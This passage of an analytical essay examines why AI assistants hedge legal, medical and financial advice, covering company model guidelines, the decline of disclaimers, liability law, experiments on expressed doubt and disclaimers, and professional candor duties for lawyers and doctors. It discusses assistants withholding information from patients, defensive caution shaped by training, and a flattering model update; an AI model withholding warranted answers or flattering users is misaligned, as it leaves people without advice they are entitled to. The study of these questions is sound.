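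OpenAI illustrates the rule with two questions. In the first, someone asks whether to buy a company's stock. The approved answer declines to give direct advice but says most people do better with broad index funds than with individual stocks. OpenAI marks a bare refusal as a violation. In the second, someone reports getting dizzy when they stand up. The approved answer says the typical cause is a sudden drop in blood pressure, suggests standing slowly, and explains when to see a doctor. OpenAI rejects the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" (the medical name for that drop).

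Neither approved answer is badly hedged. One sentence isn't enough to establish the cause of dizziness, so the softer wording is honest. The rule fits the eviction notice less well, because it is a lawyer's job to tell the tenant that her notice is invalid, regardless of the model's confidence.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already included the aim of protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. In a March 2026 article about the Model Spec, OpenAI shortened this aim to "Maintain OpenAI's license to operate", which may be only a summary. OpenAI also explains in the article that lawyers are among the staff who help write the document, and that its opening aims are not direct instructions to the model, though they should help settle ambiguous cases. So OpenAI has said that legal risk shapes the Model Spec, but not that it is the reason for any particular hedge.

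OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganized version of the spec in October 2026. Its five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Neither protecting the company nor respecting professional licensing is among them, but that alone is weak evidence that OpenAI has become less cautious about regulated advice. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain as defaults. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in practice.

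Anthropic discusses the problem more openly in its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude for frank advice that comes from real care for the person and isn't distorted by defensive caution. But it also asks Claude to consider legal harm to the company, and its instructions for the consumer apps still steer Claude away from confident recommendations on legal and financial questions. Those instructions can produce defensive advice even if Anthropic sincerely dislikes it.

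### Why did disclaimers fall while lawsuits rose?

Disclaimers nearly disappeared as the first lawsuits were filed, which suggests that fear of lawsuits is not the main reason for cautious wording. The timing weakens this evidence, though. Only a few of the early cases, such as those of Mark Walters and Megan Garcia, had begun when Sharma and colleagues finished testing in April 2025. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI that August, and Scott Winters and Bowen Wan's parents sued in 2026.

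Still, company lawyers could see the risk well before then, and a disclaimer takes up only a line. OpenAI's warnings helped it win *Walters*. A company that cared only about lawsuits would have kept the disclaimer, so something else must have mattered more.

Disclaimers may have become rarer because models improved. Among the image models that Sharma and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides accuracy. The disclaimer rate on mammograms for successive versions of GPT-4o fell from 11.7% in May 2024 to 1.7% in August and zero in November. The model probably did not become that much better at reading mammograms in six months, so a change in how OpenAI trained it is a more likely explanation.

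That change could have come from users. People who ask about a rash don't like being told that the assistant isn't a doctor, and if raters mark down answers that say so, training on their ratings will remove the disclaimer. This would explain why disclaimers disappeared but referrals stayed, since a referral can look like concern for the person. Competition would then spread the change, because no company wants to have the most tiresome assistant. By 2025, none of the four newest models included a disclaimer in more than about 2% of its answers to written questions. However, nobody seems to have measured how much raters disliked disclaimers, so the only support for this explanation is that it fits what happened.

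Companies may also have decided that they could put the warning outside the model's answers. In the Model Spec, OpenAI notes that ChatGPT has a general disclaimer on the screen. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's October 2025 terms were meant to shift as much responsibility as possible to users. OpenAI said the model's behavior stayed the same, so it could evidently strengthen its legal protection without changing the model's answers.

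ChatGPT has warned users on screen that it makes mistakes since its launch in 2022, so the disclaimer didn't exactly move there from the answers. The on-screen notice made the one in the answers dispensable. Most likely, pressure from users and competitors led companies to drop the disclaimer from answers, and they were willing to because they still had the notice and their terms of service.

### Does the law explain the remaining caution?

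The near-universal referrals and the gap between patients and doctors are more plausible effects of the law. OpenAI's rule on definitive advice draws the same line between information and advice as licensing laws do. An "and/or" rule that accepts a referral in place of a disclaimer would produce roughly the pattern seen in the two counts. Device law is also more lenient about software that makes recommendations to doctors than to patients.

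But disclaimers are less common on the subjects where the legal danger is greatest. Across all the years and models Sharma and colleagues tested, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of answers about mental health, but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medication. In 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 81% of its mental health answers and 0.3% of its medication answers. Concern about injury claims would probably have led to more disclaimers about medication, so the pattern looks more like discomfort with emotional subjects.

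Safety training could also make models cautious without legal pressure. Developers train models not to write dangerous things, partly to avoid hurting people and partly to avoid bad publicity. If that training penalizes harmful statements heavily and harmful omissions hardly at all, the model will learn to leave things out. Gringras suggests this explanation, which resembles the incentive in the lease example, with training penalties in place of damages.

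His study doesn't test the explanation, because companies don't publish the rewards they use in training. He predicted that models with more safety training would show larger gaps between patients and doctors, but the correlation across the five models was only 0.10. With so few models, that result can't rule the idea out.

Comparing companies from different countries doesn't settle whether the law causes hedging. By Claude's grading, the patient-doctor gap was 0.37 for China's DeepSeek and 0.38 for Meta's Llama 4, so withholding isn't limited to American companies. But in the study by Reis, DeepSeek gave plain or urgent referrals less often than its three American rivals. Either result could reflect differences in training unrelated to the law, and DeepSeek also has users in countries where it could be sued.

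The law probably has some influence on how firmly OpenAI's models answer legal, medical and financial questions, because the company has written a legal aim and a rule about licensed professionals into its instructions for them. There is no good evidence that the law has more influence than safety training or people's preferences. For referrals, the simplest explanation may be that models learned the habit from the many health pages and leaflets that end by telling the reader to see a doctor.

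### How to isolate the effect of the law

The claim that the law causes hedging has two parts. The first is that the law leads companies to write cautious instructions or train for caution, and the second is that this makes the answers more cautious than the evidence warrants. An outsider can easily test part of the second by asking one model a set of legal questions with known answers, with and without an instruction to avoid confident recommendations. If 90% of the answers without the instruction tell the tenant that her notice is invalid, and only 40% of the answers with it do, the instruction has a large effect.

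That experiment wouldn't show why the company wrote the instruction. Internal documents might, and the pending lawsuits could reveal some, since courts can order companies to hand over rating guidelines and emails. Without them, researchers have to look for places or times where the law differs but little else does.

One such comparison is between Texas, which exempts legal software that carries a disclaimer, and New York, which has no similar exemption. A researcher could describe equally clear defects in eviction notices from both states to an assistant and record how often it calls each notice invalid. Blunter answers for Texas would be good evidence that the law matters, but identical answers would prove little, because a company may design its assistant to satisfy the strictest state everywhere.

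The revised Product Liability Directive will allow a better test in Europe of whether liability causes hedging. It applies to new products from December 9, 2026, and covers injuries but not purely financial losses. If liability does cause hedging, hedging should increase more in European answers about health than in those about leases, and the change should be smaller or absent in the United States.

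Suppose a researcher asks the same questions before and after that date, and records how often the assistant gives a firm answer when the facts support one. These results are invented:

| Firm answers when the facts support them | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, health | 80% | 65% | −15 points |
| EU, leases | 80% | 78% | −2 points |
| US, health | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| US, leases | 80% | 78% | −2 points |

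In Europe, health answers lost 13 points more than lease answers did. In the United States, they lost 3 points more, perhaps because a new model gives more cautious medical answers everywhere. The difference of 10 points is the estimated effect of the directive. The two comparisons remove changes that affect all European answers and changes that affect health answers everywhere.

The estimate could still be wrong. If a company changed its health answers worldwide to satisfy Europe, the effect would look smaller than it was. Companies have also known about the directive since 2024 and may have adjusted early. A model already on sale may stay under the old rules until its maker substantially changes or replaces it. The researcher would therefore need to keep asking questions for a year or more and record which version answered.

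For laws already in force, such as the Illinois therapy law of 2025, outsiders often don't have the answers that assistants gave before the law took effect. Companies retire old versions of their apps, and the best record of how those versions answered people in Illinois is in conversation logs that the companies have good legal reasons not to publish.

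## What do disclaimers do to readers and to advisers?

AI companies have mostly dropped disclaimers from their assistants' answers but kept a standing notice on the screen. In most experiments, such notices barely change how much people rely on what they read. People do respond when a particular answer is marked as uncertain, though whether this helps them depends on which answers carry the warning. Disclaimers may also change the adviser's behavior, and in the best-known experiment on that question, they made it worse.

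### Doubt in the answer itself

People rely more on an answer when it sounds sure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on a model's answer to a trivia question, depending on how the answer began. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's".

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether people are more accurate when an AI expresses doubt. They gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, opened with words such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

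People in that group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% in a group whose AI never expressed doubt. Their accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 63.9%. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear, but" had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The next table separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
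|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI that sometimes did: answers without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| AI that sometimes did: answers with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |

Seeing the AI express doubt helped people mainly when its answers were wrong. It may also have made them warier of the AI in general, since they did better than the group that saw no doubt even on wrong answers that sounded sure. But they still did worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

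### The notice on the screen

A standing notice has much less effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own notice on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why a different diagnosis was correct. Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

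The trial was too small to rule out a real effect in either direction (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.46 to 2.59). The students also gave ChatGPT's advice little weight to begin with, so the notice could not have reduced their trust much. The trial can't show whether a notice protects people from wrong answers, because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses.

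Spearing, Gile and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025). They used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article arguing that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In an experiment with 603 American adults, people who saw ChatGPT's notice after the article relied on its claims about as much as people who didn't see the notice. A longer passage explaining why AI makes things up lowered people's trust in AI generally, but it didn't measurably weaken the article's influence.

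In a second experiment, with 620 people and a new article, a correction that criticized the article's arguments did reduce its influence by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). An AI company can rarely attach such a correction to an answer, because if it knew what was wrong, it could fix the answer instead.

The main evidence for fixed disclaimers comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had randomly selected to be good or bad, and could change their answer. One group's advice always ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might lack the full context. For another group, the researchers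 highlighted words that the model had generated with low confidence.

The results for the logic questions cover people whose first answer differed from the advice:

| Version of the advice | Took it when it was correct | Took it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |

With plain advice, people were 1.17 times as likely to follow correct advice as wrong advice. The disclaimer raised that ratio to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Highlighting made people less likely to follow both correct and wrong advice. In the task with jars, none of the changes to the advice significantly improved the ratio.

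A likely explanation is that a reminder to think helps people spot bad advice on a logic question because they can recheck the question by rereading it, but they can't count jellybeans hidden in the middle of a jar. Similarly, thinking harder won't show the woman with the sore calf whether she has a clot. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer they see constantly, and their participants saw it only four times.

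Studies that ask people what they would do are harder to interpret. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about health. One reply said heartburn was never dangerous and ended with a disclaimer, and 88.7% of participants said they would seek a second opinion. But 76.5% also thought the advice was inaccurate, which could by itself explain why they would seek one.

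*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a study of 52 people that included financial advice, found that a disclaimer's placement made no significant difference to how much participants said it influenced them. On a five-point scale, they rated that influence at 3.40 when the disclaimer was in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. An absent disclaimer can't have influenced anyone, so ratings like these are a poor measure of what disclaimers do. Experiments on disclaimers in legal advice are even harder to find. The LSAT questions don't fill the gap, since they test reasoning and require no knowledge of law.

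*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors and similarly found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects.

### Why a warning on every answer can't single out the wrong ones

Suppose the tenant asks an assistant 100 questions over a year, and 10 of the answers are wrong. She has time to check 20 of the 100 answers. These numbers are invented.

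| | Answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on every answer | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Selective warnings: answers with one | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Selective warnings: answers without one | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

Suppose a reader gets 100 answers from an AI assistant, ten of them wrong, and has time to check only 20. If every answer has a warning, the warnings don't help her choose which to check, and checking 20 at random will find two of the errors on average. If the assistant puts warnings on only 20 answers, and eight of the errors are among them, she can check those 20 and find all eight.

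How much she should learn from a warning depends on how much more often it appears on wrong answers than on right ones:

odds that an answer with a warning is wrong = odds before the warning × (share of wrong answers with a warning ÷ share of right answers with a warning)

Before any warning, the odds that an answer is wrong are 10 to 90. The selective assistant warns on 80% of its wrong answers and about 13% of its right ones, so its warning raises the odds sixfold, to 60 to 90, or a 40% chance of error. A fixed warning appears on every answer, so the odds don't change. Someone who thought assistants were never wrong could still learn from it that some answers need checking, but she would learn that only once. Assistants almost always advise seeing a doctor, and that advice is nearly as uninformative as a fixed warning, except where its urgency varies with the case.

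The doubt in the experiment by Kim and colleagues was also uninformative, because they assigned it at random. It helped partly because the AI was wrong so often. In the group that saw first-person doubt, accuracy was 3.0 points lower on doubted answers than on undoubted ones when the AI was right, and 8.4 points higher when it was wrong. If those rough estimates are correct, random doubt raises accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time:

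3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 8.4) ≈ 0.26

If an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time expressed doubt at random, people's accuracy on the doubted answers would fall by about 2.4 points (0.95 × 3.0 − 0.05 × 8.4), which is one measure of the harm from unwarranted hedging. If it instead expressed doubt only about answers that are wrong 40% of the time, as in the tenant's example, accuracy on those answers would rise by about 1.6 points.

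People seem to want selective warnings. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants said they would use a chatbot's stated confidence to decide which answers to check, and that a confident wrong answer would put them off using it again. The stated confidence also has to be accurate. Some participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) noticed that an AI's stated certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers, so they relied on it less.

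Companies have a commercial reason to keep their AI from expressing even honest doubt. Kim and colleagues found that people who saw an AI express doubt in the first person were less willing to use it (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25). A few participants also thought the AI expressed doubt "to absolve it of responsibility" if it was wrong. Readers who assume that doubt is legal boilerplate have little reason to check the answer, so years of real boilerplate may have made honest doubt less useful.

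Companies can also make answers easier to check. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones, while adding explanations made them rely more on both. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. For example, an assistant could tell the tenant that it is often wrong about local late-fee rules and link to the city's page on them.

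### The jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the classic experiment on how disclosure affects advisers. One person guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for an accurate guess. An adviser, who could study the jar up close, suggested a value. Some advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the guesser guessed high. The guesser learned about this conflict in one version of the experiment but not in another.

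Advisers whose conflict was out in the open exaggerated more than those whose conflict was secret. The people they advised discounted the advice, but by too little to make up for the extra exaggeration. To see how disclosure can leave someone worse off, suppose a jar holds $15 and the adviser suggests $18. The guesser, who doesn't know about the conflict, takes off $1 and says $17. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $22. The guesser now takes off $3 and says $19, which is further from the truth even though she was three times as skeptical. (These amounts are invented too.)

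Cain and colleagues gave two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may exaggerate strategically, to compensate for how much they expect clients to discount the advice. They may also feel freer to exaggerate because clients have had fair warning, an effect called moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports the same researchers' later studies of both explanations.

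Later work has limited the finding. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the harm. They put little faith in the experiments where disclosure worked well, because those often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose, whereas a doctor with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe her own advice.

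### Could a disclaimer make an AI company less careful?

The coin-jar advisers disclosed a motive to mislead, whereas ChatGPT's notice is only a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. A closer equivalent would be a notice that the company earns more when people enjoy the conversation. So the experiment is at best indirect evidence about AI companies' disclaimers.

Training could lead a model to exaggerate when its advice carries a disclaimer, though there is no good reason to think the model feels licensed to do so. If raters forgive an overconfident claim when a disclaimer follows it, the model may learn to keep the claim and add the disclaimer. Researchers could look for a related effect by telling a model in its instructions that users see a warning on the screen, then checking whether its answers become firmer without becoming more accurate.

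Moral licensing is more plausible among the staff who decide what to release. A team might find that its new model gives bad advice about medication slightly more often than they would like. If someone points out that every user sees a notice about mistakes, the team might release the model without working on it for another month. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens. OpenAI gave other reasons for releasing its flattering GPT-4o update.

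Companies also face some of the pressures that Cain and Banker describe, including competition, bad publicity and lawsuits. These pressures work best when someone notices the mistake, and people are less likely to notice an omission.

An experiment could directly measure how disclaimers affect staff. Researchers could give product managers the same test results for a medical AI assistant, tell half of them that the screen will carry a disclaimer, and ask all of them whether to release it. The experiment should include an overcautious assistant as well as a careless one. If the disclaimer made managers more willing to release only the careless assistant, it would be encouraging carelessness. But if it mainly persuaded them to replace the overcautious assistant with a franker one that was just as accurate, it would benefit users, even if none of them ever read it.

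## What must lawyers and doctors tell the people they advise?

Lawyers and doctors usually can't protect themselves with a notice like ChatGPT's. An American lawyer must give candid advice even if the client won't like it, and a doctor must mention the risks a patient would want to weigh before agreeing to treatment. Both can be penalized for leaving something out, whereas a company that fears only wrong answers can reduce its risk by saying less. Many lawyers and doctors still don't say what they should, for several reasons including fear of lawsuits.

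### Candid advice, wanted or not

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of professional conduct, and nearly every state has adopted a version of them. Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". The rule has stayed essentially the same since 1983, according to Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025).

Under the official comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 2.1 Advisor*, clients are entitled to the lawyer's "honest assessment", including unpleasant facts they would rather not confront. A lawyer may try to keep up the client's morale and put the advice "in as acceptable a form as honesty permits". But the chance that the client will find it "unpalatable" is no reason to withhold it, as the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *They Don't Call Us "Counselor" For Nothing* points out. Graciela Dela Torre fired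 her lawyer after he allegedly did what the rule asks and told her that she had signed away her right to reopen her case.

Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to keep the client reasonably informed, answer reasonable requests for information, and explain things well enough for her to make informed decisions. If the tenant with the ten-day eviction notice hires a lawyer, he should tell her that challenging the notice would only briefly delay her eviction, so that she can decide whether the delay is worth his fee.

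A lawyer can generally wait for the client to ask before giving advice. But if he knows she is planning something likely to have serious legal consequences for her, Rule 1.4 may require him to speak up. If the tenant mentions that she intends to stop paying rent, he should warn her, even though she asked only about the notice.

Rule 1.4 allows a lawyer some delay in passing on information that would harm the client. The ABA's example is a psychiatric diagnosis that the examining psychiatrist says the client shouldn't hear yet. A lawyer may never withhold information for his own convenience or interest, including news of his own mistakes. In *Formal Opinion 481* (2018), the ABA's ethics committee concluded that a lawyer must tell a current client about an error that is reasonably likely to harm her, or that would reasonably make her consider finding another lawyer. The committee found no such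 duty to former clients.

Lawyers owe courts a separate duty of candor under Rule 3.3, which can work against the client. The tenant's lawyer may argue her side as strongly as he honestly can and needn't point out every weakness in her case to the judge. But he must not knowingly make a false statement. He must cite a decision from a higher court in the same jurisdiction that directly opposes her position if the landlord's lawyer doesn't. If he learns that she gave false evidence on an important point, he must correct it, even if that means revealing a confidence.

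A lawyer's duty to disclose facts to a judge becomes much broader when the other side is absent, for example when the lawyer asks for an emergency order. He must tell the judge all the important facts he knows, including those that hurt his client, because nobody else is there to supply them. Someone who consults a single adviser is in a similar position to that judge, since she usually has nobody to tell her what the adviser left out.

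### Liability that a client can't easily sign away

An American lawyer may not agree in advance with a client to limit his liability for malpractice unless another lawyer represents the client in making the agreement. The Rhode Island Ethics Advisory Panel (2025) quotes this rule, 1.8(h)(1). The ABA banned such agreements outright until 1983, when it introduced an exception, according to The Law for Lawyers Today (2023).

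In a question-and-answer column from the law firm Stinson, a lawyer asks whether his firm's standard engagement letter could limit its liability to the $25 million that its primary malpractice insurance covers. He notes that many of the firm's vendors limit their own liability by contract, often to the amount of their fee. The columnist says the firm can't do this unless the client has independent representation. A client such as a tenant is very unlikely to hire another lawyer just to negotiate the engagement letter.

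Indirect limits can also break the rule. The State Bar of Michigan treats a clause that shortens the time for suing as a limit on liability. It also says that merely consulting another lawyer does not count as independent representation. A column from the State Bar of Arizona calls a 30-day deadline for malpractice claims a clear violation and says that agreements to arbitrate lawyer-client disputes have become more common. The ABA permits these agreements, which can keep a claim out of open court, if the client understands what she is giving up.

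A lawyer can also agree to do only part of the job, if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. For example, he might check a tenant's notice for a fixed fee and leave her to handle the hearing herself. He remains fully responsible for what he says about the notice.

Lawyers have less reason to hedge than the lease example suggests, even though they can't escape liability for their advice. A lawyer generally isn't liable for a reasonable judgment on an unsettled question if he did his research, so he can tell a client she has a 70% chance of winning without guaranteeing that she will. He also charges for the answer, and a client who pays $400 to hear only that leases vary may not come back.

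### A disclaimer on every email

American tax advisers once worked under a rule that rewarded disclaimers. Treasury Department rules known as Circular 230 govern the lawyers and accountants who represent people before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Around 2000, some advisers sold written opinions supporting dubious tax shelters. A client who had relied on such an opinion in good faith could often avoid a penalty when the IRS rejected the scheme, so the opinion was worth buying even if it was wrong. Hodaszy's *Circular Argument* traces the later rules to lawyers' part in these shelters.

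The Treasury published its response in the Federal Register (2004), and the main rules applied from June 2005. They set strict standards for "covered opinions", which could include an email about any plan with tax avoidance as "a significant purpose". For example, if an adviser told a client that she would more likely than not win on a significant tax issue, he had to set out the relevant facts, apply the law to them and explain his conclusion. Except for the most suspect schemes, he could usually avoid these requirements by stating prominently that the client couldn't use the advice to avoid penalties.

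Suppose an accountant emailed a client that she could probably deduct the cost of her home office. He would have had trouble saying when ordinary tax planning had avoidance as a significant purpose, and a full opinion might have cost more than the deduction was worth. Adding the disclaimer was free. But if she underpaid by $10,000, the usual 20% penalty would be $2,000, and in the Treasury's view the disclaimer meant she couldn't use his email in her defense.

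To be safe, most advisers put the disclaimer on everything they wrote, the Journal of Accountancy reported. In *New Principles Standard in Circular 230 Applauded as Covered Opinion Rules Die* (Freda, 2014), the tax lawyer Kathleen Ferrell said that people "were just putting a disclaimer on everything" and that the rules had not produced better advice.

The US Treasury Department removed the rules in June 2014. It explained in *Regulations Governing Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* (2014) that they had increased the burden on advisers and clients without necessarily improving the advice. It said they had also contributed to the overuse and misleading use of disclaimers, which advisers routinely attached to messages containing no tax advice. The Treasury thought the extra cost might have discouraged some people from getting written advice. It estimated that dropping the required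 disclosures would save at least $5.3 million, based on 100,000 advisers spending an average of eight minutes each. That figure left out the many hours advisers spent working out whether the rules applied.

Under the single general standard that replaced the old rules, an adviser must make reasonable efforts to find the relevant facts, consider them, and base written advice on reasonable assumptions. He may still describe "any reasonable and accurate limitations" of the advice. The accountant could now write that he hasn't seen how the client uses the room, and that the answer would change if her children also do their homework there. She would then know what to check, which she couldn't learn from the old disclaimer.

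The episode is good evidence of how advisers respond when a disclaimer lets them avoid a costly duty. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the advice, because the Treasury relied on experience and 19 public comments rather than a comparison of advice before and after. Tax advisers also had an obvious interest in lighter rules.

When the Treasury removed the rules, it dropped a useful warning about a specific conflict of interest along with the boilerplate. An adviser whose opinion helped to market a scheme had been required to say so and to tell readers to get independent advice. A commentary in Tax Notes welcomed the end of the "annoying" disclaimers but asked what would prevent the next round of aggressive tax planning.

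### What a patient would want to know

For much of the 20th century, most American courts let doctors decide how much to tell patients. A doctor who didn't mention a risk was not liable if other doctors customarily didn't mention it either. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that approach in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972).

Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI clerk-typist with pain between his shoulder blades. A neurosurgeon, William Spence, recommended an operation on his spine. When Canterbury's mother asked whether it was serious, Spence replied, "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he couldn't move his legs. Years later he still needed crutches. Spence testified that about 1% of such operations could be expected to cause paralysis. He didn't think it was good practice to tell patients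 this, because it might frighten them out of surgery they needed.

Judge Spottswood Robinson started from the patient's right to decide what happens to his body. A patient can't use that right without information, and usually only the doctor can provide it. Robinson therefore required doctors to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant in deciding whether to have the treatment. Doctors must also describe the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. They needn't list every remote danger, or dangers everyone knows about, such as infection.

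Robinson allowed two exceptions. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and may withhold information that would itself harm the patient, for instance by making him too distraught to decide rationally. The second exception doesn't let a doctor stay silent just because the truth might lead the patient to refuse treatment the doctor thinks he needs.

Even so, doctors are not liable for most failures to disclose. The undisclosed risk must actually cause harm, and the patient must show that a prudent person would have refused the treatment if properly warned. If a surgeon hides a 1% risk from 100 patients, about 99 of them will have no claim. Canterbury won only a new trial, where the jury found for Spence. American states remain divided between the test from his case and the older one, which is based on what doctors customarily tell patients.

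The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. For diabetic mothers, the chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth was 9% to 10%. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention this. She considered the risk of grave injury to the baby very small, and said that if she raised the problem with every diabetic patient, "then everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought would be bad for the mothers. The baby's shoulder did get stuck, and he was deprived of oxygen for up to 12 minutes and has cerebral palsy.

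Montgomery had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The Scottish courts held that this didn't oblige McLellan to disclose the risks, because Montgomery never asked about specific ones and medical experts had supported McLellan's silence. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would.

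The second half of that test comes from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye. Surgery carried a tiny risk of blinding the other, which mattered far more to her than it would to most people. The UK Supreme Court therefore refused to reduce materiality to a percentage. It also held that a doctor must discuss the risks in terms the patient can follow, and doesn't meet that duty by bombarding her with technical details or routinely getting her to sign a consent form.

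The judges considered the objection that the new duty would encourage lawsuits and defensive medicine. They replied that patients who understand the risks and make their own choice may be less likely to blame the doctor afterward. But in early figures, Wald and colleagues (2020) found that settled claims against the National Health Service (NHS) for failing to inform patients rose much faster after the judgment than before it. The judges' more fundamental answer, which an increase in lawsuits doesn't refute, was that respect for patients' dignity requires disclosure anyway.

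Doctors still have some discretion over which treatments they mention. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that professional opinion determines which alternative treatments count as reasonable. A doctor needn't mention a treatment she has rejected if a responsible body of medical opinion would support rejecting it.

Some courts have extended the duty to patients who decline a test. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a doctor said he had repeatedly advised a woman to have a Pap smear, which can detect cervical cancer early. She kept putting it off, and he never explained the danger of going without it. She died of cervical cancer at 30. California's highest court held that a doctor must tell a patient the material risks of refusing a recommended test. By that standard, if a doctor tells the woman with the sore calf to get a scan and she says she would rather wait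 until after her race, the doctor has to explain that she may have a clot.

### Owning up after a mistake

Doctors can also fail to be candid after treatment has gone wrong. In England, a legal duty of candour has applied to NHS hospital trusts since 2014 and to other health and social care providers since 2015. This duty falls on the organization, but doctors and nurses also owe a separate professional duty, which bodies such as the General Medical Council enforce.

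The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) explains that the duty applies when something unintended or unexpected happens during care and has caused, or might cause, death or at least moderate harm. The provider must tell the patient or family in person, apologize, explain what it knows and what it will investigate, and offer support. It must then put all this in writing. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission, can fine, prosecute or deregister a provider that doesn't comply.

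The department asked the public how well this was working, and 261 people and organizations replied. Only 23% agreed that providers comply correctly. The answers depended heavily on who was asked:

| Respondents | Number | Agree that staff know and understand the duty | Agree that providers comply correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and care professionals | 94 | 25% | 39% |
| Organizations | 54 | 21% | 31% |
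| Patients and service users | 48 | 17% | 4% |
| Family members and caregivers | 31 | 17% | 0% |

People with a grievance were probably more likely to respond, so these figures don't show how often hospitals break the rules. Even so, most of the professionals couldn't say that their own side complied. Some respondents said that staff were afraid an apology would admit liability. English law has provided since 2006 that an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, so the staff either didn't know this or weren't reassured by it. Other respondents said that providers treated the duty as a formality and sent template letters, which suggests that a duty to speak can also produce boilerplate.

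The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS, also found that some providers had not followed the duty. Penalties have been small. In the first prosecution, in 2020, a court fined the Plymouth hospital trust £1,600, plus costs, for failing to be open with the family of a 91-year-old woman who died after a procedure.

Parliament is considering a bill that would impose a broader duty on public officials. It is named after the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which killed 97 soccer fans and led the police to cover up their mistakes. The House of Commons approved it unanimously in July 2026, Lawless (2026) reported in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*. It then went to the House of Lords, according to Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026). On October 29, PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough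 Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) still referred to it as a bill.

### Does liability change how doctors treat patients?

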